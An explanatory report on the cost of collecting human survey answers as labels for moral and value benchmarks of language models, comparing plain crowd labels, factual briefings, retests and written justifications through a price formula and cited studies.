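# What reflective survey answers cost as labels for large value benchmarks

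## What is a reflective label, and how is its price worked out?

Language models are computer programs that write text in reply to text, and many people now ask them for moral advice. A value benchmark is a set of moral or value questions that researchers use to compare a model's answers with people's. Each question or scenario is an item, and one respondent's answer to one item is a label. An item usually has many labels because people disagree, and a single answer wouldn't show the disagreement.

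Unlike a benchmark of arithmetic problems, a value benchmark mostly lacks an answer key. According to the overview in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026), some builders write scenarios from a moral theory such as utilitarianism or virtue ethics, while others collect judgments from crowd workers (people who do small paid tasks online) or from internet forums whose users judge one another's conduct. A theory supplies a key only for readers who accept it, whereas anyone can check what people answered. This is probably the main reason human answers serve as the reference.

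In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) compared models' verdicts with people's on 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum. The forum's users had made 51,776 judgments, or 32 per dilemma on average. For each dilemma, the researchers asked a model for as many verdicts as there were user judgments. They then measured the gap between the share of users and the share of model replies that called the behaviour acceptable. If 60% of the users and 90% of the replies do so, the gap is 0.30. The gap was small where users nearly all agreed. On the most evenly split dilemmas, it rose to about 0.34 for the GPT models, which often repeated the same verdict.

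In such a test, human answers cost more to collect than model answers. Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) put 1,367 moral scenarios to 28 models in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, and cited speed and low cost as reasons why a survey of models can be broader than a survey of people.

### Why some researchers distrust quick answers

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) point out in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* that surveys of moral preferences for AI almost always ask each person a question only once. Critics object to this practice on several grounds, and giving respondents more time to think would address only some of their objections.

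Critics have objected to Delphi, a model that Jiang and colleagues trained on 1.75 million human moral judgments. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the judgments came mostly from educated crowd workers in the United States, and that presenting Delphi as a future source of moral judgment blurred the line between describing what people think and prescribing what they should do. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) went further, attributing the whole project of training a morality model on crowd judgments, without an ethical framework, to a category error. Asking the same workers to reflect for longer would not resolve these complaints, because the sample would be no more representative and the answers would still be opinions. A benchmark also requires a weaker claim than Delphi did, since it can measure how far a model differs from a group of people without assuming that the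 group is right.

Reflection is more likely to correct the errors that Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021) describe in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*. Ignorance, forgetfulness, inattention, confusion, powerful emotion and bias distort people's moral judgments by those people's own standards. Someone who learns that she misread a scenario, for example, will usually want to change her answer. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg therefore look for the judgment a person would make without such errors, which they consider a better guide to deeply held values. A single click doesn't show whether one of these errors affected the answer.

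Studies that ask people the same moral question more than once find that part of the answer is temporary. In *How Stable Are Moral Judgments*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) had people rate dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several others, twice, 6 to 8 days apart. On average, 49% of the ratings changed at least a little, and in 14% of cases a person held a verdict in one round but not in the other. In two studies, Boerstler and colleagues asked which of two patients should get the only available kidney, and repeated some of the pairs in up to ten sessions over two weeks. People departed from their own usual choice about 10 to 18% of the time on pairs that divided the respondents, but rarely on pairs where nearly everyone agreed (1% of the time or less in the larger study). Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the exercise with 404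 people who completed at least three sessions. Answers changed 6 to 20% of the time, and changed more often when the scenario contained more trade-offs.

The doubt therefore applies mainly to disputed items, where Russo and colleagues found that models differed most from people. It is less clear that haste makes answers unstable. In the kidney studies, slower answers were less stable, which suggests that hard choices make people both hesitate and change their answers. Accidental clicks also explain little. When Boerstler and colleagues added a window asking respondents to confirm each choice, people went back in under 2% of trials on the repeated pairs.

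A benchmark that uses only the share of people on each side may not be affected when individuals change their answers. If seven people in a hundred switch from A to B and seven others switch from B to A, the share stays the same. Boerstler and colleagues measured how stable individuals' answers were but did not test the stability of the group's overall answer.

### Four ways to collect a label

A reflective label is an answer collected through a procedure that should make the respondent think longer or know more before answering. Every design except the plain label produces reflective labels. A plain label is an answer that a respondent gives once, straight after reading the item, with no briefing, justification or delay. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) collected roughly this kind of answer for *MoCa*. They showed 206 short stories about causes and moral choices to people on a crowdsourcing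 platform and gathered 25 yes-or-no answers per story, 5,150 in all.

In an informed survey, respondents read a factual briefing before they answer. An early form is the Information-and-Choice Questionnaire, which sets out a policy decision, gives information such as the consequences of each option, and then asks for a choice. *Providing Information in Public Opinion Surveys* (1996) reports its use with 991 people in a nationwide survey on ways of generating electricity. Respondents rely on what they read. In *A critical test of the choice questionnaire for collecting informed public opinions* (1997), different information led to different choices, so whoever writes the briefing influences the answers. An informed label also measures what the public may think once it knows more about an issue, rather than what it thinks now. *Providing Information in Public Opinion Surveys* describes the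 questionnaire as suited to this purpose.

A delayed retest puts the same item to the same respondent again after days or weeks. Each round is called a wave, and the loss of respondents between waves is called attrition. If the two answers differ, the researcher must decide whether to keep the later one, average them, or drop both. Keswani and colleagues give no single rule for which answer a model should match, because a change of mind after reflection deserves weight and a lapse from fatigue does not, and the answers alone do not show which happened. The design also does not require respondents to think about the item between waves.

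With a justification prompt, respondents write reasons along with their answers. Each forum judgment that Russo and colleagues gathered includes such a rationale, although no researcher prompted or paid for it. These reasons can reveal differences that yes-or-no answers cannot. The ten values that models mentioned most often made up 81.6% of all the values in their rationales, while the ten that people mentioned most often made up 35.2% of theirs. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar object that existing tests mainly measure whether models match human judgments and may miss moral reasoning. Written reasons would allow such tests to compare more than the judgments.

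### The price of a label, an item and a benchmark

The cost of human answers can mean the price of a label, an item or a benchmark. The price of a label covers one usable answer, the price of an item covers K answers, and the price of a benchmark covers N times K answers, where K is the number of respondents who answer each item and N is the number of items. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, use the same two letters and treat their product as the budget that a researcher has to divide. They give 3 to 5 as the usual K in evaluation data, which suits a builder who wants one agreed answer per item better than one who wants to see how people disagree.

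With 50 respondents per item, 2,000 labels cover only 40 items, and 5,000 items need 250,000 labels. A survey firm that can deliver thousands of careful answers may therefore be offering only a few dozen finished items.

### The price formula

All the designs can share one formula:

price per usable label = w(1 + f)(F/m + t) / y

- w is the respondent's pay per hour.
- f is the fee that the crowd platform charges, as a fraction of that pay, so w(1 + f) is what an hour of a respondent's time costs the researcher.
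- F is the fixed time in hours: the part of each session that the researcher pays for whatever the number of items, such as consent, instructions and any briefing that all the items share.
- m is the number of items in a session, which makes F/m the portion of fixed time that falls on each item.
- t is the time in hours that a respondent spends on one item.
- y is the usable share, the fraction of paid labels left after attention checks, exclusions and attrition.

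The formula divides the cost of a single session by the number of usable labels it produces. A session lasts F + mt hours, costs w(1 + f)(F + mt), and produces m labels, of which ym are usable. Dividing by y assumes that the researcher also pays for the discarded answers. If only half the labels are usable, each usable label costs twice as much as it would if all of them were.

Adding more items to a session reduces F/m but not t, so it can lower the price only so far. Reflective designs affect different terms in the formula. A briefing for the whole session adds to F, while a separate briefing for each item adds to t, as does a written justification. A delayed retest requires payment for a second session and usually lowers y as well. The formula covers only payments for respondents' time, not the hours researchers spend writing items or checking briefings.

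### The running example

Using the same example for every design makes them comparable. The example's values are assumptions, set close to published values where those exist, and no study used exactly this set.

| Quantity | Assumed value |
|---|---|
| Items (N) | 1,000, of 100 words each |
| Respondents per item (K) | 50 |
| Session length | 20 minutes |
| Fixed time (F) | 3 minutes, or 0.05 hours |
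| Pay (w) and platform fee (f) | $12 an hour plus one third, $16 in all |
| Silent reading speed | 238 words a minute |
| Time to choose an answer | 10 seconds |
| Usable share (y) | 0.855 |

A thousand items is somewhat fewer than Russo and colleagues or Scherrer and colleagues used, and several times what Nie and colleagues used. The moral stories in *MoCa* average 72.5 words and the causal ones 162, so 100 words is between the two. Fifty respondents is more than the 25 or 32 answers per item in these collections. Keswani and colleagues paid $12 an hour. The usable share is the fraction of people who passed the attention check in the first wave of the sacrificial-dilemma study, 394 of 461.

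The example's 10 seconds, which exclude reading time, are somewhat generous. Boerstler and colleagues recorded mean response times of 7.5 to 9.8 seconds per kidney choice, with medians of 5 to 7 seconds, and those times presumably include looking at the patients' features.

Reading takes up most of the time spent on a plain label, so reading speed matters more than any other time in the table. Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at 238 words a minute (95% confidence interval 230 to 246), below the 300 that researchers had long quoted. Most adults fall between 175 and 300. Adults read fiction slightly faster, at 260 words a minute, because its words are shorter, and items in story form may fall between the two averages. Brysbaert found no evidence for his suspicion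 that people read faster in short tests, which would have mattered for 100-word items. The sample is the weak point because most participants were university students, and in one comparison students read 248 words a minute while people from the wider community read 218.

For a plain label, reading 100 words at 238 words a minute takes about 25 seconds, and making the choice brings the time per item to 35 seconds. Three minutes of fixed time leave 17 minutes of the session, enough for 29 items. Spreading the fixed time across those items adds about 6 seconds to each, so the researcher pays for a little over 41 seconds per label. At $16 an hour that is $0.184, and dividing by 0.855 gives about $0.215 per usable label. One paid hour yields about 74 usable labels. Each item's 50 labels cost about $10.75, and the whole benchmark costs about $10,750.

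The price varies noticeably with how fast respondents read and choose. With the other assumptions unchanged, and as many items as fit into the 17 minutes, it falls to $0.18 if respondents read 300 words a minute and rises to $0.27 if they read 175. At the community sample's 218 words a minute, it is $0.23. If respondents need only 5 seconds to choose, the original $0.215 falls to just under $0.19.

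## What does a plain crowd label cost?

The running example assumes that an hour of a respondent's time costs $16. A university spends that much if it pays the recommended minimum on Prolific, a website where researchers recruit and pay people for online studies. Prolific's *What is your pricing?* lists $8 an hour as the lowest pay allowed and recommends at least $12. The company adds a fee of one third of the pay for universities and non-profit organisations, and 42.857% of the pay (30% of the total bill) for all other customers. An AI company that collects its own labels at $12 an hour therefore spends $17.14 an hour.

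CloudResearch runs a competing platform called Connect, which charges academic and non-profit researchers 25% and everyone else 40%. Its minimum pay is $7.50 an hour, and it treats $10 as the baseline for collecting data fast.

Many older datasets came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks that closed permanently on 30 September 2026 (Amazon Mechanical Turk, *FAQs*, 2026). Its last fees were 20% of the workers' pay, plus another 20% for any task that ten or more workers did (Amazon Mechanical Turk, *Pricing*). The fee for a benchmark with 50 respondents per item would have been the full 40%, so very cheap labels in older papers probably reflect low pay rather than low fees.

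Putting the current rates into the running example gives these prices for a plain label on a 100-word item:

| Platform and customer | Pay per hour | Fee | Cost per hour | Price per usable label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prolific, university | $12.00 | 33.3% | $16.00 | 21.5 cents |
| Prolific, company | $12.00 | 42.857% | $17.14 | 23.0 cents |
| Prolific, university, minimum pay | $8.00 | 33.3% | $10.67 | 14.3 cents |
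| Connect, university | $12.00 | 25% | $15.00 | 20.2 cents |
| Connect, company | $12.00 | 40% | $16.80 | 22.6 cents |
| Connect, university, minimum pay | $7.50 | 25% | $9.38 | 12.6 cents |

At $12 an hour, the choice of platform and type of customer changes the price by less than 3 cents. Pay matters more, but the table's figures hold only if badly paid people answer as carefully as others. If the usable share falls from 0.855 to 0.57, paying $8 instead of $12 saves nothing. In its advice on rewards, Prolific warns that its minimum may not keep people engaged, and cites a study of Mechanical Turk workers in which fair pay and realistic completion times had a large effect on the quality of answers. Prolific earns a percentage of what researchers pay, so this advice should be read with some caution, though it also warns that very high rewards can bias a sample because people on low incomes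 may feel forced to take the study.

### What does a more representative sample cost?

Prolific charges nothing beyond its standard fee for a representative sample or for its existing filters on who may take part. How representative a sample is depends on the traits it matches. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) presents Community Alignment, a large multilingual collection of people's choices between model replies. Parts of the collection are balanced on age, gender and ethnicity, but the paper reserves the term "representative" for a separate survey that also matched the population on education and region.

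Either kind of matching still draws on people who have signed up for paid online work. Kirk, Whitefield, Röttger and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited crowd workers from many countries but caution that such workers are digital natives with their own incentives for taking part. A sample can match the population on age and still include only people who like filling in surveys.

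A probability panel deals with this problem during recruitment. The survey firm draws people at random, for example from a list of postal addresses, so that nearly everyone in the population has a known chance of being invited. These panels are more expensive because finding and persuading people who did not volunteer takes more work. In the price formula, the panel's charge replaces w(1 + f). If a panel charged five times as much per hour as Prolific (an illustrative multiple), the plain label would cost $1.08. The same money would buy answers from five times as many volunteers, which would reduce random error but would not bring in people who never volunteer. The extra expense makes sense for a claim about what a country's adults think, but much less for a first test of whether models and people differ at all.

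### How does the length of an item change the price?

A choice between two short profiles, such as two patients who need a kidney, takes about 7 seconds, which costs 3.1 cents at $16 an hour. A 100-word vignette takes about 35 seconds to read and answer, which costs 15.6 cents. A personal dilemma like those people post on advice forums may run to 400 words. Reading it at 238 words a minute takes 101 seconds and choosing takes another 10, so the label costs 49 cents.

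Adding the fixed time and the discarded answers gives the full price:

| Item | Time per item | Items per session | Price per usable label | Price of 50 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two short profiles | 7 seconds | 145 | 4.3 cents | $2.15 |
| Vignette of 100 words | 35 seconds | 29 | 21.5 cents | $10.75 |
| Dilemma of 400 words | 111 seconds | 9 | 69 cents | $34.65 |

The long dilemma costs 16 times as much as the pair of profiles, a far larger difference than any between platforms. Both estimates are probably too low. Few people would make 145 choices in a row carefully. In a shorter session of 40 choices, the cost rises to 6 cents per label because the three minutes of fixed time are spread over fewer answers. Long dilemmas give people more to weigh. If they need 30 seconds to decide instead of 10, only seven dilemmas fit into the session and each label costs 89 cents.

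A builder can therefore save more by cutting words than by looking for a cheaper platform. Scherrer and colleagues' ambiguous scenarios average about 52 words, including the two possible actions, and a label for an item that short would cost about 14 cents. But cutting words also removes detail, which in a personal dilemma may be what people disagree about.

### What have existing datasets paid?

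Nie and colleagues, who used Prolific for the *MoCa* stories, give the fullest account of costs. They paid $2,500 for 205 hours of work and received 5,150 answers, or 49 cents and 2.4 minutes per answer. A fee of one third raises the price to about 65 cents, three times the price in the running example.

Longer stories and shorter sessions explain part of the difference. The stories average 135 words, or 34 seconds of reading. Each participant saw only five or six, so three minutes of fixed time would add about 33 seconds per story. With 10 seconds for the choice, the formula gives 77 seconds per answer, just over half the 143 seconds Nie and colleagues paid for. The rest may come from slow readers, pauses, hesitation over hard cases, and a generous estimate of session length. If the running example underestimates time by the same factor, its plain label costs about 40 cents instead of 21.5.

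Other datasets give less direct comparisons, because their annotators did more than choose an answer. Scherrer and colleagues spent $4,600 to hire about 100 annotators at $15 an hour through Surge AI, a data-labelling company. Three annotators read each scenario, so the 1,367 final scenarios took 4,101 readings, at about $1.12 each. The true figure is somewhat lower, because annotators also read scenarios that the researchers later dropped. In one reading, an annotator might have to answer ten questions about broken rules for each of the two actions. The money paid for a description of the scenarios and a check that the easy ones were easy, but annotators never said which action they preferred in the ambiguous ones.

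Kirk and colleagues had people talk with language models, often about values or controversial subjects, and rate the replies. They paid £9 an hour, or about £14,850 for 1,500 people, which is £9.90 each. This total probably leaves out any platform fee, because £9.90 covers 66 minutes at that rate, close to the 55 to 65 minutes stated in the consent form. According to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, the typical participant held six conversations. Each therefore cost about £1.65, including a share of the opening survey. Most of that money paid for writing messages and reading replies, which a benchmark with fixed items does not need.

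A single rating of a short text is closer to a plain label. For *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) asked 4,309 people in 21 countries to rate the offensiveness of social media comments on a five-point scale. Each person rated 40 comments, and the median time was 13 minutes, or just under 20 seconds per comment. Pay followed local rules and differed between countries, but at $16 an hour each rating would cost about 9 cents. This is the best evidence here that a label can cost less than 10 cents at fair pay, if the text is short and the question stays the same throughout the session.

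### Are verdicts from Reddit free?

Russo and colleagues got their 51,776 verdicts for free from the forum r/AmITheAsshole, where they gathered 22,451 posts from the second half of 2024, with 684,360 replies. At the prices above, 51,776 answers to 400-word dilemmas would cost nearly $36,000.

The researchers could use only a small part of this material. Language models train on Reddit, so a model might recognise a post and repeat the verdict it received. To prevent this, the researchers had a model retell each dilemma in neutral language. They then asked the model three times whether the retelling seemed to come from the forum, and kept the 7.2% of posts that it never identified as forum posts. As a result, the models judged a retelling, while the forum's users had judged the original post with all its detail and tone. A paid survey could show both groups the same text.

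The labels also come from people who enjoy judging strangers on an English-language forum and who can read earlier replies before adding their own. Only some commenters had stated their age or gender. For the rest, Russo and colleagues estimated age, gender and political leaning from the other forums where each person had posted. These estimates are too rough to correct the sample as a survey firm would. Researchers also cannot order more verdicts on a dilemma that drew few replies, or ask about a subject that nobody posted about. Forum verdicts suit a study of how models handle everyday disagreement among the forum's users, but they are poor labels for a benchmark that has to cover chosen topics or a known population.

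### What does a researcher pay besides wages?

Some paid answers are useless. Davani and colleagues mixed five plainly inoffensive comments into each person's set and removed everyone who misjudged even one. They also let people say they did not understand a comment, and left those answers (2 to 6%, depending on the region) out of the later analysis. Nie and colleagues rejected answers that came too quickly.

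The price formula assumes that the researcher pays for all discarded work, but platforms let researchers avoid paying for some of it. Prolific does not charge for people who give up or run out of time, although people screened out by the researcher's own questions receive a small payment. Connect gives researchers up to 14 days to review an answer before it pays the respondent automatically. If a researcher paid for none of the discarded labels, the price in the running example would drop from 21.5 to 18.4 cents. Strict reviewing can save at most that much, and someone would have to check the answers and refuse pay to people who may have made an honest mistake.

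Pilots are cheap by comparison. If 50 people each take one 20-minute session to test the wording, they cost $267 at the example's rates.

Staff time is also a substantial cost. For *MoCa*, two graduate students spent about 70 hours copying stories from published papers and preparing them. One of them, the lead author, was unpaid, and the other received $1,025. Marking up the passages that matter in each story cost another $500. Together this paid work cost 61% of what the crowd earned, or $7.40 per story, even though the students did not have to invent any stories. These costs grow with the number of items but not with the number of people who answer each one, so a benchmark with many items and few respondents per item spends a larger share of its money on staff. The staff work also took longer than collecting the answers. The students prepared and marked up the stories at intervals between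 March 2021 and May 2022, and the crowd supplied all its answers in September 2022.

More demanding tasks need more supervision. The Community Alignment researchers put every participant through a training phase, inserted attention tests and had people audit the written explanations. Training adds to the fixed time in the formula, so it is worthwhile only when each person then does a lot of work. The median participant in that project completed 26 conversations.

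### What if a respondent is a machine?

A respondent can paste an item into a chatbot and click the answer it recommends, or leave the whole survey to software. Mint's *Amazon shuts down Mechanical Turk* (2026) mentions a 2023 study by researchers in Switzerland that found as many as 46% of Mechanical Turk workers used AI models to complete tasks. Those workers had to write summaries, so a model saved them far more effort than it would on a choice between two options. The figure is therefore a poor guide to multiple-choice surveys. It also predates software that can operate a web browser by itself.

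In a value benchmark, even a modest share of answers passed on from a model makes people look more like models. Suppose a share c of respondents pass on a model's answers. If a share p of people and a share q of model replies call some behaviour acceptable, the survey will record (1 − c)p + cq. The measured gap between people and the model then shrinks from |q − p| to (1 − c)|q − p|. For example, if 60% of people and 90% of model replies call the behaviour acceptable, and one respondent in ten uses the model, the survey will record 63% and a gap of 27 percentage points instead of 30. Collecting more answers from the same crowd would not correct this.

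The usual checks catch careless people better than machines. A minimum response time stops someone who clicks at random, but software can be programmed to wait. Control questions with obvious answers do not help much either, since Scherrer and colleagues found that most models choose the commonsense action when a scenario is clear-cut. Replacing two of the session's 29 items with control questions raises the price of a label only from 21.5 to 23.1 cents.

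Vetting people before they reach the survey costs about as much. In August 2023, CloudResearch doubled the fee for its Mechanical Turk tools from 10% to 20% of pay. It attributed the increase to the time and resources needed to keep the marketplace usable after people outside the United States had got into studies and supplied poor data. On pay of $12 an hour, the extra 10% adds 1.6 cents per usable label in the running example. On Connect, the standard fee covers vetting with CloudResearch's own screening software. Such vetting can keep out false accounts and people who misstate where they live, but a real person who passes can still use a chatbot in another window.

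## What does reading a briefing first add to the price?

An informed survey adds reading time to each session. At the running example's reading speed, a 300-word briefing takes about 76 seconds, which costs 34 cents, or 39 cents per usable label after the allowance for discarded answers. A plain label costs 21.5 cents in all, so a briefing that serves only one item costs nearly twice as much as the label itself.

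If every item in the running example has its own briefing, the time per item rises from 35 to 111 seconds, the same as for a 400-word dilemma. A session then fits 9 items instead of 29, and a usable label costs about $0.69.

If the items come in groups of five on the same topic, one briefing can serve the whole group. The briefing takes 76 seconds and the five items take 176 seconds, a little over four minutes in total. Four groups fit into a session, so each respondent answers 20 items, and each usable label costs about $0.31.

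| Design | Briefing time per item | Items per session | Price per usable label | Price of 50 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No briefing | none | 29 | 21.5 cents | $10.75 |
| One briefing for the whole session | 3 seconds | 26 | 24 cents | $12.00 |
| One briefing for every five items | 15 seconds | 20 | 31 cents | $15.59 |
| One briefing for every item | 76 seconds | 9 | 69 cents | $34.65 |

Using one briefing for a whole session saves more than shortening separate ones. Halving each separate briefing to 150 words lowers the price from 69 to 48 cents. A builder would have to cut each one to about 60 words, or two or three sentences, to reach 31 cents. A shared 1,000-word briefing costs only 30 cents per label, even though it takes over four minutes to read.

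Items in a benchmark can share a briefing if they rely on the same facts. One explanation of dialysis, waiting lists and survival after a transplant could serve hundreds of choices between kidney patients. Questions about regulating one technology could also share a briefing. The forum dilemmas that Russo and colleagues used cannot, because a quarrel over a wedding has no facts in common with a quarrel over rent. Many such dilemmas would gain little from a briefing anyway, since the item already contains most of what a respondent needs to know.

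A builder can also plan for items to share briefings by writing five items on each of 200 topics instead of one on each of 1,000. The benchmark then covers fewer topics and is more vulnerable to a biased briefing, which would push the answers to all five items the same way. With separate briefings by different writers, some biases might cancel out.

### How long are real informed surveys?

Researchers in the Netherlands have used the Information-and-Choice Questionnaire for several surveys on energy. In *Informed public opinion in the Netherlands*, 995 people from a representative sample took the role of policymakers who had to meet the country's energy demand in 2030 while halving carbon dioxide emissions. They evaluated experts' information on seven ways to do this, including wind power, nuclear energy and the underground storage of carbon dioxide.

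*Informed public opinions on CO2 mitigation options in the Netherlands* (Mastop, de Best-Waldhober and colleagues, 2014) describes a later version, also with seven options. Respondents practised the rating method, read background information and took a knowledge test. They then judged the consequences of each option and chose four of the seven. The first few options take up one or two pages each. If a page holds 400 words, the background and seven options come to at least 3,200 words, or more than 13 minutes of reading.

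The researcher also pays for the time respondents spend evaluating what they read. According to the Sociometric Research Foundation's *The Choice Questionnaire*, respondents have to rate the advantages and disadvantages of the options before they can choose. *Providing Information in Public Opinion Surveys* explains that the aim is to help people use the information as well as to supply it.

The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation runs a similar kind of survey, which it calls a policymaking simulation. In its *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 1,202 adults read a common introduction to AI and decided whether they favoured six proposals, such as government tests for new AI programs and a treaty against autonomous weapons. They also rated 26 arguments for and against. The researchers told respondents to expect about 20 minutes. At the running example's rates,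 a session of that length with six decisions costs $1.04 per usable decision, almost five times the price of a plain label.

Twenty minutes looks too short. The questionnaire contains well over 4,000 words, which take about 17 minutes to read at average speed. It also has 40 questions besides those on age, income and education, and even at five seconds each, answering them adds more than three minutes. If the typical respondent needed 25 minutes, each usable decision would cost $1.30.

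A second item on the same topic can require much less reading. In the same questionnaire, the first proposal, on testing AI programs before release, needed a long explanation and ten arguments. The second, on auditing programs already in use, needed only about 150 words and no arguments of its own, because respondents had just read a debate that applied to both.

In 2026 the Maryland researchers asked about AI again, much more briefly. The questionnaire in the Program for Public Consultation's *Common Ground in the Battleground* (2026) has at least 59 questions. Seven are about AI, and these total about 280 words and include no arguments. A question of that length takes about 20 seconds to read and answer, so a usable label would cost 12.5 cents in the running example, an eighth of the price of a decision in the long version. The Program for Public Consultation's *Common Ground 2026* (2026)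 reports that 2,509 adults took part nationally and 19,564 in competitive states and districts. National support for the five proposals that appeared in both years differed by only one to six percentage points, although the wording and dates also differed.

The short form only partly replaced the long one. In March 2026, 1,200 adults took the Program for Public Consultation's *Survey on Democracy* (2026), which was again expected to take 20 minutes, but only some of its questions came with arguments.

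People take such surveys alone and online, according to Participedia, a collection of methods for involving the public in decisions. A deliberative poll costs far more, because a sample of people meet to discuss the briefing in moderated groups, often over a weekend. At the example's rate, twelve hours of discussion would cost $192 per person, before travel, rooms or moderators. If each person then answered 20 questions, that would be almost $10 per answer.

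### What does a conversation before labelling cost?

An expected duration is a weak basis for a budget. Measured times are available for a different kind of preparation, in which people recall their own experience instead of reading facts. Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026) tested it in *Activating the Annotator* with 104 people from Prolific. The researchers had written 30 short posts about immigration, religion or gender that people with different backgrounds would probably read differently. Each person judged ten, which gave 1,040 annotations.

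Sixty participants first went through a procedure called AXLE. They read an 80- to 150-word account of a public dispute, such as a town meeting about housing for migrants. They then answered a language model's questions about their own lives, one at a time, for up to five turns. The model used their answers to write a first-person account of at least 120 words, which the participant could reopen while labelling. The other 44 participants skipped this procedure.

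Both groups then did the same work. They rated how harmful each post was, named the group it targeted, wrote at least 50 words of reasons and rated how relevant the post felt to their own identity or experience. At the end they read other people's differing answers and wrote a reflection of at least 80 words.

The median session lasted 51.4 minutes with the conversation and 43.8 without it. The median time on everything except labelling was 18.6 minutes with the conversation and 7.9 without it. The extra 10.7 minutes would cost $2.85 per person in the running example, or 33 cents per usable label when each person judges ten items. The full sessions would cost $1.60 per usable label with the conversation and $1.37 without it. Both figures are high largely because every item required written reasons.

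Session times differed by less than preparation times, which suggests that the prepared group worked slightly faster. In their Appendix F, Munir and colleagues report a mean of 197.7 seconds per item with the conversation and 209.9 without it. This difference may well be due to chance. Its p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the conversation had no effect on speed, is 0.072 when every annotation counts as a separate observation. But annotations by the same person are not independent, and the p-value for total labelling time, with one figure per person, is 0.409.

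From the medians, Munir and colleagues project that the two procedures would take equally long at about 48 items per person. They call the projection illustrative and acknowledge that it ignores fatigue. At more than three minutes per item, 48 items would take over two and a half hours. If the conversation does not make people faster, there is no break-even point, and a longer session only spreads its cost over more labels. Over 48 items, the conversation would add 7 cents per usable label instead of 33.

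Reading a briefing first appeared to change the answers. Prepared participants rated the posts as more harmful (3.12 against 2.78 on a five-point scale) and more relevant to themselves (3.35 against 2.94), and they disagreed with one another more. Munir and colleagues count the disagreement as a success because they wanted to bring out different interpretations, but they concede that some of the effect may come from participants guessing what the study was looking for. They also chose unusually ambiguous posts, so they expect smaller effects on ordinary material.

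These results don't show what a factual briefing would do, since nobody learned anything new about immigration or religion. But they do raise doubt about spreading one preparation over many items. Two coders read 120 written reasons from 12 prepared participants and could detect no connection to the participant's own account in 44% of them. Those reasons drew on the writer's own experience or knowledge 30% of the time, which is not clearly different from the 21% in the unprepared group. If briefings work the same way, a respondent may read one briefing for five items and use it for only two or three. Each label would still cost 31 cents, but some would be little better informed than plain ones.

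If respondents answer after reading a language model's account of their own experience, the labels may reflect the model as well as the person, much as they do when respondents consult a chatbot. Of the 12 accounts that the coders compared with the conversations, five contained at least one claim or change of tone that the participant's words did not support.

Longer preparation can still be cheap per label if the same people label a great deal. In *Annotator in the Loop* (Schmer-Galunder, Wheelock and colleagues, 2024), each annotator had a 30-minute interview, three 90-minute training sessions and two and a half hours of practice. This took 7.5 hours, compared with a contract of 17 hours a week for ten weeks. If 50 people each prepared for that long and answered all 1,000 items of the running example, the preparation would cost $6,000, or 12 cents per label before any losses. But Schmer-Galunder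 and colleagues used discussion to bring annotators closer to a common understanding of words such as "respect" and "compassion". A value benchmark needs to preserve disagreement, so its builders could copy the long engagement but not the discussions.

### Who writes the briefings?

The price formula doesn't include the work of writing the briefing. Mastop and colleagues thank three experts for helping to define the policy problem and 16 more for evaluating the information. A committee of seven, with members from universities, an energy company and an environmental organisation, then reviewed the text several times, including the final version in everyday language. The researchers also tested it on students from pre-vocational secondary schools. The experts and committee members, 26 people from outside the research team, helped to prepare information on seven options. The expert material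 fills more than 40 pages of the report.

The Maryland questionnaire on AI needed less text, but its 17 footnotes cite the bills, policy reports and news articles behind the proposals and arguments. According to the Program for Public Consultation's *Methodology*, the researchers also program every survey in English and Spanish and test it on several dozen respondents before the full launch. Building a benchmark in several languages would also mean paying to translate each briefing and to check that no translation changed the facts.

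Even with a much lighter process, writing the briefings can cost more than paying the respondents. If a 300-word briefing takes three hours to research, write and check, at $40 an hour, a thousand separate briefings cost $120,000, while the respondents cost about $34,650. If every five items share a briefing, the 200 briefings cost $24,000 and the respondents about $15,600, so sharing saves more on writing than on reading. At 50 labels per item, the writing adds $2.40 per label with separate briefings and 48 cents with shared ones.

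Preparing a briefing, like other staff work, costs the same however many people answer, so polling organisations can afford careful ones. The Maryland researchers put six proposals to 1,202 people. If their material had taken 100 hours to prepare at $40 an hour, it would have cost about 55 cents per decision. With only 50 respondents, it would have cost $13.33 per decision.

A language model could cheaply draft the briefings for people to check. This would save some of the three hours, though probably not most of the checking. It would also let a model choose which facts respondents see before they give the answers that researchers will use to judge models. A builder who does this should at least have people choose the facts for each briefing.

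### How can a researcher tell whether people read the briefing?

Researchers usually check that respondents have read a briefing by asking a comprehension question. A 30-word question takes about 18 seconds to read and answer. Adding one to every briefing raises the price from 69 to 89 cents when each item has its own briefing, and from 31 to 35 cents when five items share one. If 15% of respondents fail and the researcher discards their labels, the prices rise to $1.05 and 41 cents.

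Discarding those labels also changes the sample, because people who read slowly or have less schooling may fail more often. Letting them reread the text and try again would keep more of them but take longer. General attention checks can't replace questions about the text, because someone can pass them without reading the background on AI. The Maryland researchers, for example, ask respondents to pick the odd one out from three days of the week and a month.

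Respondents who skim make the design look cheaper than it is. The Program for Public Consultation disqualifies respondents who move through the early part of a survey at roughly three times the average reading speed. This removes people who only click through, but someone just below that speed, who would finish a 300-word briefing in about 25 seconds, still passes.

Suppose half the respondents skim each separate briefing in 26 seconds and the other half read it properly in 76. The average falls to 51 seconds, 11 items fit into the session instead of 9, and the apparent price per label drops from 69 to 57 cents. But only half the labels come from people who read the facts. If the researcher counts only those as usable, each one costs $1.13. A researcher who recorded only average times in a pilot would calculate the price as 57 cents.

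A researcher can keep the briefing on screen for a minimum time, but that doesn't guarantee that people read it. *A critical test of the choice questionnaire for collecting informed public opinions* reports different choices between groups, which suggests that at least some respondents take in the briefing. But a minority of careful readers could produce a difference in group averages, so the difference doesn't show how many people read the text.

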